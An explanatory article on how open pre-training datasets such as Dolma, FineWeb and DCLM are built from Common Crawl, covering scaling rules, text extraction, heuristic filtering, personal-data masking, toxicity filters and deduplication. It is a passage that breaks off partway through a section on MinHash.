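# How open pre-training datasets are built, and what limits them

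## What open pre-training datasets are and how they are judged

An open pre-training dataset is a collection of text, often trillions of tokens long, that anyone can download and use to train a language model. Well-known examples are Dolma, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory; FineWeb, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets; and DCLM-Baseline, from a group of universities and companies. Most of their text comes from Common Crawl, a free archive of the public web.

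Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model reads ordinary text and learns to predict each next token (a word or piece of a word). *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) explains that this skill is widely useful because almost any task with words can be written as a passage to continue. For example, a model that correctly continues "The French for 'good morning' is" has answered a question. Later stages, which teach a model to hold a conversation or follow instructions, use far less text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes a recent family of models from Ai2, puts the share of computing power used for the base model, the model before those later stages, at over 90%.

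### Why a model needs trillions of tokens

Until 2022 most developers of very large models trained them on about 300 billion tokens and put any extra computing power into more parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher, a DeepMind model, had 280 billion, so each saw fewer than two tokens per parameter. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, asked whether that was a good use of the money. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each, and recorded the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. One of their three methods of analysis fits the loss with a short formula:

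L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because text is not perfectly predictable. The term with N shrinks as the model grows, and the term with D shrinks as it trains on more tokens. A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the training runs.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed compute budget, doubling the model's size halves the number of tokens it can be trained on. The loss is lowest when one per cent more parameters would reduce it as much as one per cent more tokens, which happens when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. In practice α and β are nearly equal, and if they are exactly equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is (B/A)^(1/α) for any budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025)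 gives this derivation and notes that with α at about 0.35, a ratio of 20 requires B to be about 2.85 times A.

This is the source of the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with 1 billion parameters should be trained on about 20 billion tokens, one with 175 billion on about 3.7 trillion, and one with a trillion on about 21 trillion. They tested this by training Chinchilla on the same computing budget as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test. As the budget increased, two of their three estimation methods had model size and text growing at almost exactly the same rate. The third, a fitted formula, had text growing faster, which would slowly raise the ratio.

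The rule minimizes the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, but ignores the compute needed to run it afterwards. A small model trained on more tokens than the rule recommends takes little compute to run, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers now deliberately overtrain small models. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, for example, was pre-trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, about 170 per parameter. So even builders of modest models want trillions of tokens. The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the quality of the text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication of the original analysis, cites a finding that the ratio is lower when the text is better. Better text can therefore to some extent replace more text, which is why builders put effort into cleaning and selecting web pages.

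### Common Crawl and its two formats

Crawling the web takes money and expertise. According to Penedo and colleagues, some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, run their own crawls, but many builders start from Common Crawl, a non-profit that the entrepreneur Gil Elbaz founded in 2007 to give researchers without their own crawlers access to web data. Common Crawl has collected pages since 2008 and offers a free archive of more than 10 petabytes. It cites a 2024 Mozilla Foundation study which found that at least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its data. Filtered Common Crawl data made up more than 80% of GPT-3's training tokens.

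The archive gains a new snapshot about once a month. The newest, from November 2026, holds 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes before compression, by Common Crawl's count. Each snapshot is a sample of the web. The crawler, CCBot, selects pages partly by how close a site is to the densely linked core of the web, so well-connected sites are more likely to be included. It also follows robots.txt, the file that specifies which pages of a website crawlers may fetch.

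Successive snapshots overlap heavily. Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) report in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* that the month's crawl contained 2.14 billion pages, 0.7 billion of them from addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Some of the other two thirds will have changed since they were last crawled, but doubling the number of snapshots should yield much less than twice as much distinct text.

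Two of Common Crawl's file formats matter for training data. WARC files hold the raw response from the web server, including the page's full HTML with its menus, scripts and advertisements. WET files hold only the plain text extracted from that HTML, and Common Crawl's *Web Archiving File Formats Explained* (2024) recommends them for work that needs only the text. They are also much smaller. In the August 2026 snapshot, the compressed WARC files total 84.78 tebibytes and the WET files 5.84. But the WET text still contains a good deal of menu text and other boilerplate. C4, RedPajama and the first Dolma were built from WET files, while FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline and Dolma 3 were built from text newly extracted from the raw pages, as the next section describes. Even the raw files omit parts of very long documents, because the crawler cut them off at 1 mebibyte until March 2025 and has cut them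 off at 5 mebibytes since.

### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Most models trained on this archive come without their training data. Outsiders can use a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, through a service, but they can't see its parameters or its data. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, such as one from Meta's Llama, Mistral or Google's Gemma series, but Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) observe in *DataComp-LM* that the makers describe the training data only coarsely, if at all. A fully open model, such as Ai2's Olmo, Stanford's Marin or the Swiss model Apertus, comes with its data and training code as well. Ettinger and colleagues also publish intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training.

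Describing data and releasing it are separate decisions, and *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) lists some of the ways developers have combined them. DeepMind described how it prepared Gopher's text but released neither the text nor the model. Meta released the first LLaMA and described its data clearly, but did not release the data. The makers of Falcon released the model and part of the corpus. By Llama 2, Meta's description of its pre-training data had become vague, and developers' descriptions have generally become vaguer too.

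Developers seldom explain why they keep their training data private. Penedo and colleagues write that companies treat their curation methods as trade secrets. This makes commercial sense, because the basic architecture of these models is public and much the same everywhere, while the choice of text has a large effect on what a model can do. The law probably plays a part too. Soldaini and colleagues left Books3, a collection of books, out of Dolma because it was central to lawsuits over AI and copyright, although LLaMA had trained on it. Publishing a corpus makes a developer easier to challenge, since the developer has to be ready to defend every source in it and has to worry about the personal information it spreads.

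When a company keeps its pre-training data secret, outside researchers can't check whether a test's questions were in that data, or trace a model's output to the documents it learned from. Open datasets exist largely to make this work possible, and to let people outside a handful of firms train competitive models.

### The main open datasets

| Dataset | Year | Builder | Size in tokens | Source |
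|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 2019 | Google | 160–175 billion | One Common Crawl snapshot |
| The Pile | 2020 | EleutherAI | 300–387 billion | A mixture, with one Common Crawl snapshot |
| RefinedWeb | 2023 | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | About 600 billion (public part) | Common Crawl |
| RedPajama v1 | 2023 | Together | About 1.2 trillion | Imitation of LLaMA's mixture of web and other text |
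| RedPajama v2 | 2023 | Together | 30 trillion, lightly curated | 84 Common Crawl snapshots |
| Dolma | 2024 | Ai2 | 3.06 trillion | Common Crawl (81%), code, Reddit, papers, books, Wikipedia |
| FineWeb | 2024 | Hugging Face | 15 trillion at release, now over 18.5 trillion | Common Crawl: 96 snapshots at release, now 110 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2024 | University of Washington, Apple, Toyota Research Institute and others | 3.8 trillion | Common Crawl up to the end of 2022 |
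| Dolma 3 | 2025 | Ai2 | Pool of 9.31 trillion, training mix of 5.93 trillion | Common Crawl (76% of the mix), academic PDFs, code, mathematics, Wikipedia |

The ranges for C4 and The Pile are there because sources disagree. Li and colleagues give the lower figures, and Soldaini and colleagues give the higher ones. Some of the disagreement may come from using different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. Dataset builders don't share a standard tokenizer (Dolma's count uses LLaMA's, and FineWeb's uses GPT-2's), so a difference of ten or twenty per cent between two entries means little.

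Larger differences can also mislead, because the datasets are at different stages of preparation. RedPajama v2 is nearly raw text, with labels so users can do their own filtering. DCLM-Baseline is what remained of a 240-trillion-token pool after its builders discarded more than 98% of it. FineWeb is in between, with light filtering and a lot of text left. Penedo and colleagues estimated that its original 15 trillion tokens were enough to train a model of more than 500 billion parameters, using the rule of 20 tokens per parameter.

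FineWeb has also kept growing. Hugging Face's documentation page for the dataset gives a total of 18.527 trillion tokens as of the 11 July 2025 version, with snapshots running to June 2025. In June 2026, Hugging Face still listed 11 July 2025 as the date of the last update.

### Judging a dataset by training on it

A trillion-token corpus is too large for anyone to read, and one that looks clean to a human may still produce a poor model, so builders compare datasets by training models on them. In a data ablation, they take two versions of a corpus, such as one with a particular filter and one without it. They train identical small models on the same amount of text from each, keeping everything else fixed, and see which does better on a set of tests. Li and colleagues point out that without these controls, it is often impossible to tell whether a model is good because of its data or because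 it had a better architecture or more computing power.

Three scores recur in the results:

- MMLU is a set of exam-like multiple-choice questions in 57 academic subjects, on which guessing scores 25% and human experts average 89.8%.
- HellaSwag is a test of common sense in which the model picks the most plausible ending for a short description of an everyday scene.
- CORE is DCLM's average over 22 tasks, HellaSwag among them, with each task rescaled so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1.

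CORE rescales scores so that lucky guesses don't inflate the average. On a test with four options, 25% becomes 0 and 62.5% becomes 0.5. A model fresh from pre-training can only continue text, so for FineWeb, Hugging Face compared the probabilities the model assigned to the full wording of each possible answer.

Penedo and colleagues used this method for every design choice in FineWeb. Their test models had 1.71 billion parameters and the same architecture as Llama. To judge a filter, they trained on about 28 billion tokens, close to the amount the 20-to-1 rule gives for a model of that size. They trained on 350 billion tokens for some experiments on duplicate removal and to confirm that the gains from successive steps added up. For each version of the dataset, they trained two models with different random samples of the text and different random starting values, then averaged the scores,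 because chance alone can separate two models by as much as a weak filter does. They trained more than 70 models, using about 80,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At $2 an hour, the price that Ettinger and colleagues assume, that is about $160,000, compared with $2.75 million for training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.

DCLM turns the procedure into a public contest. Li and colleagues extracted the text of every Common Crawl page from before 2023 into a pool of 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens. A participant picks one of five scales, receives a random part of the pool, selects a training set from it, trains a model with a fixed recipe, and tests it on 53 tasks. A separate track lets participants add text from other sources.

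| Scale | Parameters | Training tokens | H100 hours | Pool to select from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400M-1x | 412 million | 8.2 billion | 26 | 469 billion |
| 1B-1x | 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 240 | 1.64 trillion |
| 3B-1x | 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 740 | 3.18 trillion |
| 7B-1x | 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 3,700 | 7.85 trillion |
| 7B-2x | 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 7,300 | 15.7 trillion |

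Models at the 1x scales are trained on 20 tokens per parameter, and those at 2x on 40. Testing datasets at small scales is useful only if the ones that win there also win at larger scales. Li and colleagues ran ten curation methods at several scales and correlated the results with those at 7B-1x. The correlation was 0.838 for the smallest models, 0.956 for the 1B scale and 0.982 for the 3B scale. They call these rank correlations, but they report Pearson's r, which measures how closely the scores fit a straight line, and ten methods are a small sample. Even so, the 1B scale looks like a good trade, because a run there uses about a fifteenth of the compute of one at 7B-1x and predicts its result closely. The smallest models need far less compute still, but relying on them will sometimes mean choosing the wrong dataset.

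None of these tests go beyond 7 billion parameters. At every scale, DCLM's pool is about 57 times larger than the training set, a surplus that real projects may lack. A participant can throw away 98% of the text and still have enough for one full pass, so there is no penalty for filtering very strictly. A developer who wants to train on several trillion tokens does not have that much to spare, so a recipe that wins under DCLM's rules might not leave them enough text.

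Small test models can also miss changes that would help a large model, because they do no better than chance on difficult tasks. Penedo and colleagues therefore kept only benchmarks on which small models beat chance, improved steadily during training and scored about the same from one random sample to the next. This is sensible, but it limits what the experiments can detect. Most of the eight benchmarks they chose test common sense and none tests programming, so a filter could delete every page of code without lowering the scores. Hugging Face warns that code is probably scarce in FineWeb because of some of its filters, and advises users to add a separate code dataset.

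For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues used a broader set of 43 tasks, including mathematics and code. They averaged related tasks to reduce noise and used measures that show progress even when a small model cannot yet answer correctly. They dropped some tests, including BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which models tended to swing between favouring the more common answer and the rarer one. They also kept four benchmarks out of development, because a team that tunes its data against the same tests for months will end up with data that suits those tests.

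A related worry is leakage, in which a crawl picks up benchmark questions from the web and a model may then score well because it has seen the answers. How much this distorts comparisons is unclear. Li and colleagues chose not to remove test questions from their pool and released tools for finding them, so that others could study the effect. They also ask every participant to report the overlap.

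In this literature, a "high-quality" corpus usually means one that produces good scores on tests like these. Soldaini and colleagues use the term "quality filter" reluctantly, because they consider the criteria such filters use to select text "inherently ideological". If a kind of writing doesn't improve any benchmark score, ablations give builders no reason to keep it.

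## From web pages to clean text

Most of what Common Crawl stores is not prose. Builders extract the readable text from the HTML, then filter pages by URL, language and rules about what normal writing looks like. They also mask some personal data and remove some toxic text. Projects order these steps differently, mostly to save computing time, because a page that fails a check will usually fail it whenever the check runs.

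### Extracting the text

An HTML page is a tree of elements such as headings, paragraphs, menus and scripts, and an extractor must identify which ones contain the main text. The tool that produces Common Crawl's WET files keeps nearly everything a visitor could read. The open-source tools trafilatura and resiliparse try to leave out the menus and notices.

Li and colleagues compared all three for DCLM. They extracted text with each, applied the same heuristic filters, and trained models at the benchmark's 1B scale. They also measured page length and speed on a sample of about 900,000 pages.

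| Extractor | CORE (out of 100) | Average over all 53 tasks | Tokens per page | Megabytes per second per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WET files | 20.7 | 12.2 | 2,824 | – |
| trafilatura | 24.5 | 12.5 | 1,179 | 0.56 |
| resiliparse | 24.1 | 13.4 | 1,329 | 4.55 |

Resiliparse and trafilatura both give clearly better CORE scores than the WET files. Trafilatura scores slightly higher on CORE and resiliparse on the wider average, so neither is clearly better overall. Li and colleagues chose resiliparse because it is eight times faster. Assuming the reported speeds are for compressed files, the August 2026 snapshot would take about 5,700 core-hours with resiliparse and about 46,000 with trafilatura.

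One of their examples is a 1990 New York Times list of flea markets. The WET version opens with a request to upgrade the browser and ends with an index of the newspaper's sections, which together take up far more lines than the list. Trafilatura returns little except the list. Resiliparse also keeps the date and a note about the digitized archive. Both leave in a stray "Continue reading the main story".

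Penedo and colleagues found the same advantage for FineWeb. They compared trafilatura with WET files before applying any filter except a check for English, and trafilatura's text gave the better model. In DCLM's test the gap remained after heuristic filtering, so later filtering doesn't seem to repair a poor extraction. Li and colleagues suggest that extraction partly explains the results of a larger test, in which C4, Dolma and RedPajama, all built from WET files, scored between 34.2 and 35.3 on CORE, while RefinedWeb, built with trafilatura, scored 36.9. The four datasets differ in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than a controlled one.

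Another way to remove menus is to delete paragraphs that recur across groups of pages. Dolma (Soldaini et al.) did this with the existing tool CCNet, which deleted about 70% of all paragraphs, mostly headers and navigation.

### Blocking addresses and identifying the language

Checking a page's address takes almost no compute, and doing it first avoids extracting text from pages that fail. The usual tool is the UT1 blocklist. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022), which introduced a version of the OSCAR web corpus, describes UT1 as a collection of lists by theme (adult, gambling, blogs and so on) that schools typically use to control internet access. Fabrice Prigent maintains UT1 and updates it two or three times a week. The adult list has about 3.7 million entries.

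FineWeb used the blocklist only against adult content. *FLUX* (2026), a more recent pipeline, rejects any site that appears in any of the list's categories, which removed 0.26% of its text. Three more filters search page addresses for banned words and together removed less than 0.1%. The most lenient rejects a page only after two matches, presumably to spare innocent addresses such as one containing "Essex". The amounts removed are small, but the list was made for schools rather than to identify bad writing, so blocking every category may remove good blogs.

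Most projects identify a page's language with fastText, a small and fast text classifier that gives each page a probability for each language it knows. FineWeb and Dolma 3 keep a page if its English score is at least 0.65. Dolma's threshold was 0.5, and even that removed 61.7% of the data by size. *MAP-Neo* (2024), which describes a bilingual model and its open training data, uses a threshold of 0.8 for its English text. A higher threshold gives purer English but loses more pages that mix languages or contain very little text.

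### Rules from earlier datasets

The remaining text contains a lot of junk. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes much of this junk as machine-generated spam, made of keyword lists, boilerplate or strings of special characters. Crawling errors also produce pages that repeat the same passage many times, and training on these can cause problems such as the model repeating itself. Deduplication might catch such pages later, but a simple rule catches them with less computation.

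Most projects start from the filtering rules of MassiveText, the corpus that DeepMind built for Gopher, but often change the thresholds. Some of these rules check whether a page looks like natural language, and others check how much it repeats itself.

| What the rule measures | A page stays if the value is | Corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 50 to 10,000 | MAP-Neo |
| Typical word length | 3 to 10 characters | Dolma, MAP-Neo |
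| Very common words such as "the" | At least 2, and at least 6% of all words | MAP-Neo |
| Symbols per word | At most 0.10 | Dolma |
| Symbols per word | Below 0.5 | MAP-Neo |
| Lines ending in an ellipsis | At most 20% | MAP-Neo |
| Lines starting with a bullet point | At most 90% | MAP-Neo |
| Characters in duplicated lines | Below 20% | MassiveText, FineWeb's first pass |

The limits on symbols differ by a factor of five, which suggests that the exact values depend a good deal on judgement. The thresholds are also designed for English, and *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* warns that they may delete too much text in other languages.

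Together, though, the rules help. Penedo and colleagues applied the blocklist, the English check and the original MassiveText thresholds to 96 snapshots, leaving about 36 trillion tokens. A model trained on the filtered text beat one trained on unfiltered text. In *From Data to Device*, Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on German pages that similar rules had rejected. It scored worst of the six they compared, although it still learned something.

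C4 contributed a second set of rules. It drops lines that don't end in a punctuation mark, mention JavaScript or refer to a cookie policy or terms of use. It also drops whole pages that are very short, contain the placeholder text "lorem ipsum" or contain a curly bracket. Penedo and colleagues became interested in these rules because C4, despite its small size, was still beating their dataset on HellaSwag, the test of common sense. They applied the rules to the 2019 snapshot from which C4 came:

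- The punctuation rule gave the largest gain of any single rule but removed around 30% of all tokens.
- The curly-bracket rule removed 2.8% and a rule on word lengths 4.3%, each for a small gain.
- The rules on "lorem ipsum", JavaScript and policy notices removed less than 0.5% each, too little to be worth a training run.
- All the rules except the punctuation rule, applied together, removed about 7% and beat the punctuation rule on its own.

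FineWeb therefore kept every rule except the punctuation rule, which removed far too much text for the improvement it gave. The curly-bracket rule is a more doubtful choice than these results suggest, because program code is full of curly brackets and FineWeb's benchmarks don't cover programming.

Soldaini and colleagues had made the opposite choice for Dolma. In their tests with a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the punctuation rule alone beat both the full C4 set and the full MassiveText set. Combining it with the MassiveText rules worked best, so they kept that combination and dropped C4's other rules. The punctuation rule marked 22.73% of characters for removal, and the MassiveText rules marked 15.23%.

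The two results probably differ because the starting text differed. Dolma's WET text was full of menu items and buttons, and a rule against unpunctuated lines is a crude way to delete them. Trafilatura had already taken most of these out of FineWeb's text, so more of the lines the rule deleted there would have been headings, lists and captions. Dolma also throws away a whole page if the rule removes more than half its lines. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of websites dominated by machine-generated text, found that this discarded many valid pages because of boilerplate, so it used the rule to clean pages but not to reject them.

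### How FineWeb designed its own rules

Earlier builders mostly looked at the data and wrote rules to delete what looked bad. Penedo and colleagues wanted a more systematic method and found one by accident. While testing ways to remove duplicates, they produced two versions of a single 2013 snapshot, and models trained on one did clearly worse than those trained on the other.

They computed more than 50 statistics for the pages in both versions, such as the number of lines, the average length of a word and the amount of repetition. For each statistic they compared the two distributions and looked for ranges of values that were more common in the worse version. For example, pages in which fewer than 12% of lines end with punctuation were much more common there, so 0.12 became a candidate threshold. This gave them 16 candidate rules, some of them variants of the same measure. They ran a data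 ablation for each on the 2019 snapshot, and kept three that remove a page if:

- at most 0.12 of its lines end with punctuation (10.14% of tokens removed);
- at least 0.1 of its characters are in duplicated lines (12.47% removed);
- at least 0.67 of its lines are shorter than 30 characters (3.73% removed).

Together the rules removed about 22% of tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1 point, which put the dataset ahead of C4. The first rule is a milder form of C4's. It drops whole pages instead of single lines, and removes about a third as many tokens. The second rule, on duplicated lines, has a limit of 0.1, half of MassiveText's. The paper's appendix gives this limit as 0.01, and gives the share of tokens removed by the rule on short lines as 3.37% instead of 3.73%.

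The appendix results also cast doubt on how well these tests could separate one rule from another. All 16 candidates scored between 42.03% and 42.93%, and the three chosen rules scored 42.85%, 42.78% and 42.65%. The lowest and highest scores both came from rules on average line length, which Penedo and colleagues did not adopt. Removing all pages whose lines averaged fewer than 56 characters gave 42.12%, while what appears to be the same rule applied to a random half of those pages gave 42.93%. It is hard to see why removing half of these pages should work so much better than removing all of them, so gaps of this size are probably partly chance. The evidence for the full set of filters is stronger than the evidence for any single rule, because a longer run confirmed that the full set helped.

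### One page under the rules

The effect of these rules is easier to see on a single page. Here is an invented one, as an extractor might return it.

| Line of text | Characters | Ends with punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| Mending a flat tyre | 19 | No |
| Posted by Marta on 4 May | 24 | No |
| Turn the bike upside down and take off the wheel. | 49 | Yes |
| Use two plastic levers to lift one side of the tyre over the rim, then pull out the inner tube. | 95 | Yes |
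| Pump up the tube, hold it under water and watch for bubbles. | 60 | Yes |
| Dry the tube and rub the spot around the hole with sandpaper. Press on a patch. | 79 | Yes |
| Share this page | 15 | No |
| Share this page | 15 | No |
| Read our cookie policy | 22 | No |

We assume that the page's address is on no blocklist and that fastText scores the page well above 0.65 for English. The page has 78 words, above the minimum of 50, and their average length of 3.9 characters is within the allowed range of 3 to 10. "The" and "and" alone make up 15% of the words, so the page has plenty of common words. The two "Share this page" lines contain 8% of the characters, well under MassiveText's limit of 20%.

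C4's rule on policy notices then deletes the last line, leaving eight lines and 356 characters for FineWeb's rules. Half the lines end with punctuation, well above the 12% minimum, and half are shorter than 30 characters, below the 67% maximum. The duplicated lines now hold 8.4% of the characters, which is within the 10% limit given in the main text but over the 1% limit given in the appendix. Under the main text's limit, FineWeb keeps the page, including the share buttons.

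C4's punctuation rule would have deleted the title and byline as well as the buttons. Dolma would have dropped the whole page, because five of the page's nine original lines have no final punctuation. FineWeb could also have dropped it after a worse extraction. If the extractor had left in a dozen menu items such as "Home" and "Log in", 16 of 20 lines would have been short, and the third rule would have removed a good set of instructions.

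### Personal data and toxic text

Web pages contain email addresses, phone numbers and more sensitive personal information, which language models sometimes reproduce. Dolma's builders judged that model-based detectors would be too slow for a corpus of that size, so they used regular expressions, which match text patterns, to find email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers. If a page had five or fewer, they replaced each with a placeholder, which affected 0.02% of pages. They deleted pages with more than five, another 0.001%. Neither step affected model performance, as expected with so few pages changed.

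Projects differ in how they handle personal information. FineWeb masks email addresses and public IP addresses in its public release. Gold and colleagues also mask bank account and credit card numbers. Li and colleagues gave personal information in DCLM's pool no special treatment, because they wanted the pool to stay representative of the raw web. They rely on Common Crawl to honour deletion requests, and they kept each file matched to its Common Crawl original so that they can make the same deletions in the pool.

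Patterns only find personal data that has a recognizable format, so they miss a paragraph about a named person's illness or debts. For the academic PDFs in Dolma 3, Ettinger and colleagues used language models to judge whether a document linked sensitive facts to an individual and whether it was the kind people publish. By that test, a conference paper with its authors' names and employers can stay, but a bank statement can't. This filter removed 4.9% of the PDFs. PDFs are not web pages, so the figure doesn't show how much personal data Dolma's patterns missed, but it suggests that the patterns covered only a small part of it.

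Methods for removing toxic text also vary a lot. C4 discarded any page with even one word from a list of obscenities, so it would also have dropped a news report that quoted one. Gold and colleagues used such a list too, but rejected a page only if more than 0.5% of its words were on it. Soldaini and colleagues trained two fastText classifiers on a public set of labelled comments, one for hate speech and one for sexual or otherwise explicit content. They ran both on every sentence and deleted sentences that scored above a threshold.

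They tried the filters at two thresholds. At 0.4 the filters removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the text, and at 0.0004 between 29.1% and 34.9%. The stricter setting generally gave better models, but they chose the looser one because the stricter one would have left them short of their target of 2 to 3 trillion tokens. Their other filters removed mostly different text, so the losses added up.

We can learn little about toxicity from this result. A filter that deletes a third of the web removes far more than hate speech and pornography, and part of the gain may come from removing other junk. The benchmarks measure common sense and knowledge, so they would not show whether a model had become less abusive. Soldaini and colleagues also note that existing toxicity detectors discriminate against minority groups, so a strict threshold could remove a disproportionate amount of what those groups write.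 FineWeb avoids that risk because it filters only by web address, but its documentation warns that a significant number of toxic documents remain.

### What the rules leave of Common Crawl

Dolma 3 applies these steps to nearly the whole archive. Ettinger and colleagues started with 104 snapshots, from 2013 to the end of 2024, and extracted 252.6 billion documents with resiliparse. Their filters closely follow DCLM's, which come from RefinedWeb.

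| Step | Documents removed (billions) | Share of pool | Share of processing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked addresses | 2.3 | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Too short or too long | 103.4 | 40.4% | 8.0% |
| Too many symbols, too few letters | 56.5 | 22.1% | 4.1% |
| Repetition within the page | 32.1 | 12.5% | 31.4% |
| Deleting bad lines, then ruined pages | 7.1 | 2.8% | 10.0% |
| Not English | 6.2 | 2.4% | 14.3% |
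| Questionable sentences | 9.3 | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The remaining quarter of the processing time went to classifiers that score documents but don't remove any at this stage. The percentages imply a starting pool nearer 256 billion, so the rows don't quite add up to the published totals.

The line-level step deletes lines with too many digits or with phrases such as "items in cart" and "read more". The last step uses rules for spotting questionable sentences from MADLAD-400, a multilingual dataset. Ettinger and colleagues found that only two of these rules improved their data, one against heavy use of capitalized words and one against a list of suspicious patterns. They drop a page if at least 20% of its sentences fail, or if it has fewer than five sentences, a minimum that the invented page about the tyre just meets.

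The English check removed only 2.4% of the pool, compared with 61.7% of the data in the first Dolma. The share was small mainly because Ettinger and colleagues moved the check close to the end to save time. By then, the other rules, written with English in mind, had presumably deleted most pages in other languages. The whole process cost about $11,300, a tiny fraction of the cost of training the larger Olmo 3 model.

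At the end, 38.8 billion documents remained (38.7 billion by the appendix's count), about 15% of the original number. The share of text kept is probably higher, because the length filter removed the most documents and many of them must have contained only a few words.

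## Removing duplicates

Pages that pass the filters still include many copies. Common Crawl revisits the same addresses for years, aggregators and mirror sites republish other sites' articles, and many websites print the same notice on every page. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), an analysis of ten large corpora, found 1.8 million copies of a notice telling visitors to register before logging in within one corpus, OSCAR. Mixing open datasets adds more copies, because most of the datasets come from Common Crawl. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a paper on small models for phones and similar devices, reports mixing Dolma 3's web text, DCLM, FineWeb-Edu (the part of FineWeb that a classifier rated as educational) and other sources. Removing copies from this mixture cut 11.6% of its tokens.

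### What copies cost

A model usually learns less from a page it has already seen, so copies waste computing power. Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured this waste in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on text in which 90% of the tokens came from documents that appeared once and 10% came from a smaller set of documents repeated up to thousands of times. They estimated how much computing power a model trained without repetition would need to reach the same loss. For the largest model, the waste peaked at about a third of the computing power, when the smaller set was repeated roughly 100 to 150 times.

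A tiny set repeated thousands of times and a large set repeated a few times both did less damage than sets between these extremes. This may be because a model can easily memorize a tiny set, and a few repeats of a large set are close to ordinary training. The most harmful number of repeats fell as models grew, from about 1,400 at 34 million parameters to about 155 at 344 million. If the trend continued to 7 billion parameters, about eight copies would do the most harm. That is a long extrapolation, and Chudnovsky and colleagues warn that the formula breaks down for very large models. Their figures for wasted computing power are also rough, because the curve used to calculate them is based on six training runs.

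Models are also more likely to reproduce text that they have seen many times. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicate text from the input of models in use, summarizes the evidence. Lee and colleagues found in 2022 that removing repeated passages cut word-for-word memorization about tenfold. Carlini and colleagues found that memorization grows with the logarithm of the number of copies. Near-copies add to memorization at about 0.8 times the rate of exact copies.

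### Exact hashing and Bloom filters

A hash function turns a text of any length into a number of fixed length, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and different texts almost never do. To remove exact copies, a program hashes every document and keeps one document per hash. Dolma 3 uses 128-bit hashes. With 38.7 billion documents, the chance that at least two different documents share a hash is about two in a billion billion.

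Exact hashing misses near-copies because changing one character gives an unrelated number. Suppose another site copies the previous section's invented page about mending a flat tyre, but changes "Posted by Marta on 4 May" to "Posted by Jonas on 9 June". Exact hashing would treat the two pages as different documents.

Programs can also look for copies of smaller pieces of text, but storing a hash for every piece takes a lot of memory. A Bloom filter needs less. It is a long row of bits, all 0 at the start, with several hash functions that each turn an item into a position in the row. To add an item, the program sets the bits at its positions to 1. If a later check finds a 0 at any of an item's positions, the item is new, so the filter never misses a repeat. If all the bits are 1, the item is probably a repeat, but other items may have set those bits, so the filter sometimes reports a new item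 as a repeat.

Li and colleagues give the formula for the rate of these false alarms, with n items, m bits and k hash functions:

ε = (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

The best number of hash functions, k, is −ln ε / ln 2, where ε is the false-alarm rate. A rate of 1% requires about 7 hash functions and 9.6 bits per item, however long the items are. Li and colleagues estimate that a corpus of a trillion tokens needs 6.5 terabytes of memory for a rate of one in a trillion. A rate of 1% needs a sixth of that.

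They accept a 1% false alarm rate because a single match isn't enough to delete text. Their program splits each document into lines and checks every run of 13 tokens. It deletes a line if more than 80% of its runs are already in the filter, and the whole document if more than 80% of all its runs are. If a document has 100 runs and 60 are real repeats, more than 20 of the other 40 would have to be false alarms for the program to wrongly delete it. The chance of that is below one in 100 million.

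The program ignores lines of fewer than 13 tokens, so Jonas's byline would not keep his copy from being removed. An earlier setting checked lines of 5 tokens or more, and Li and colleagues noticed that this would remove ingredients such as "1 stick of butter" from recipes. At the 7B-2x scale, the 5-token minimum gave an MMLU score of 32.5, compared with 44.3 for the 13-token minimum, though the two runs also divided up the data differently.

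This method compares each document with everything the program has already read, so it would remove a page assembled from pieces of fifty others, even if the page did not closely resemble any one of them.

### MinHash

MinHash compares whole documents and finds those that are mostly alike. It treats a page as the set of all its runs of a few consecutive words, five in FineWeb's case. The Jaccard similarity s of two pages is the number of runs they share, divided by the number of different runs in both pages together:

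s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

After FineWeb's filters delete the cookie notice, Marta's page has 74 words, which make 70 five-word runs if we ignore punctuation. Jonas's byline changes 8 of them. The two pages share 62 of their 78 distinct runs, so their similarity s is 0.79.

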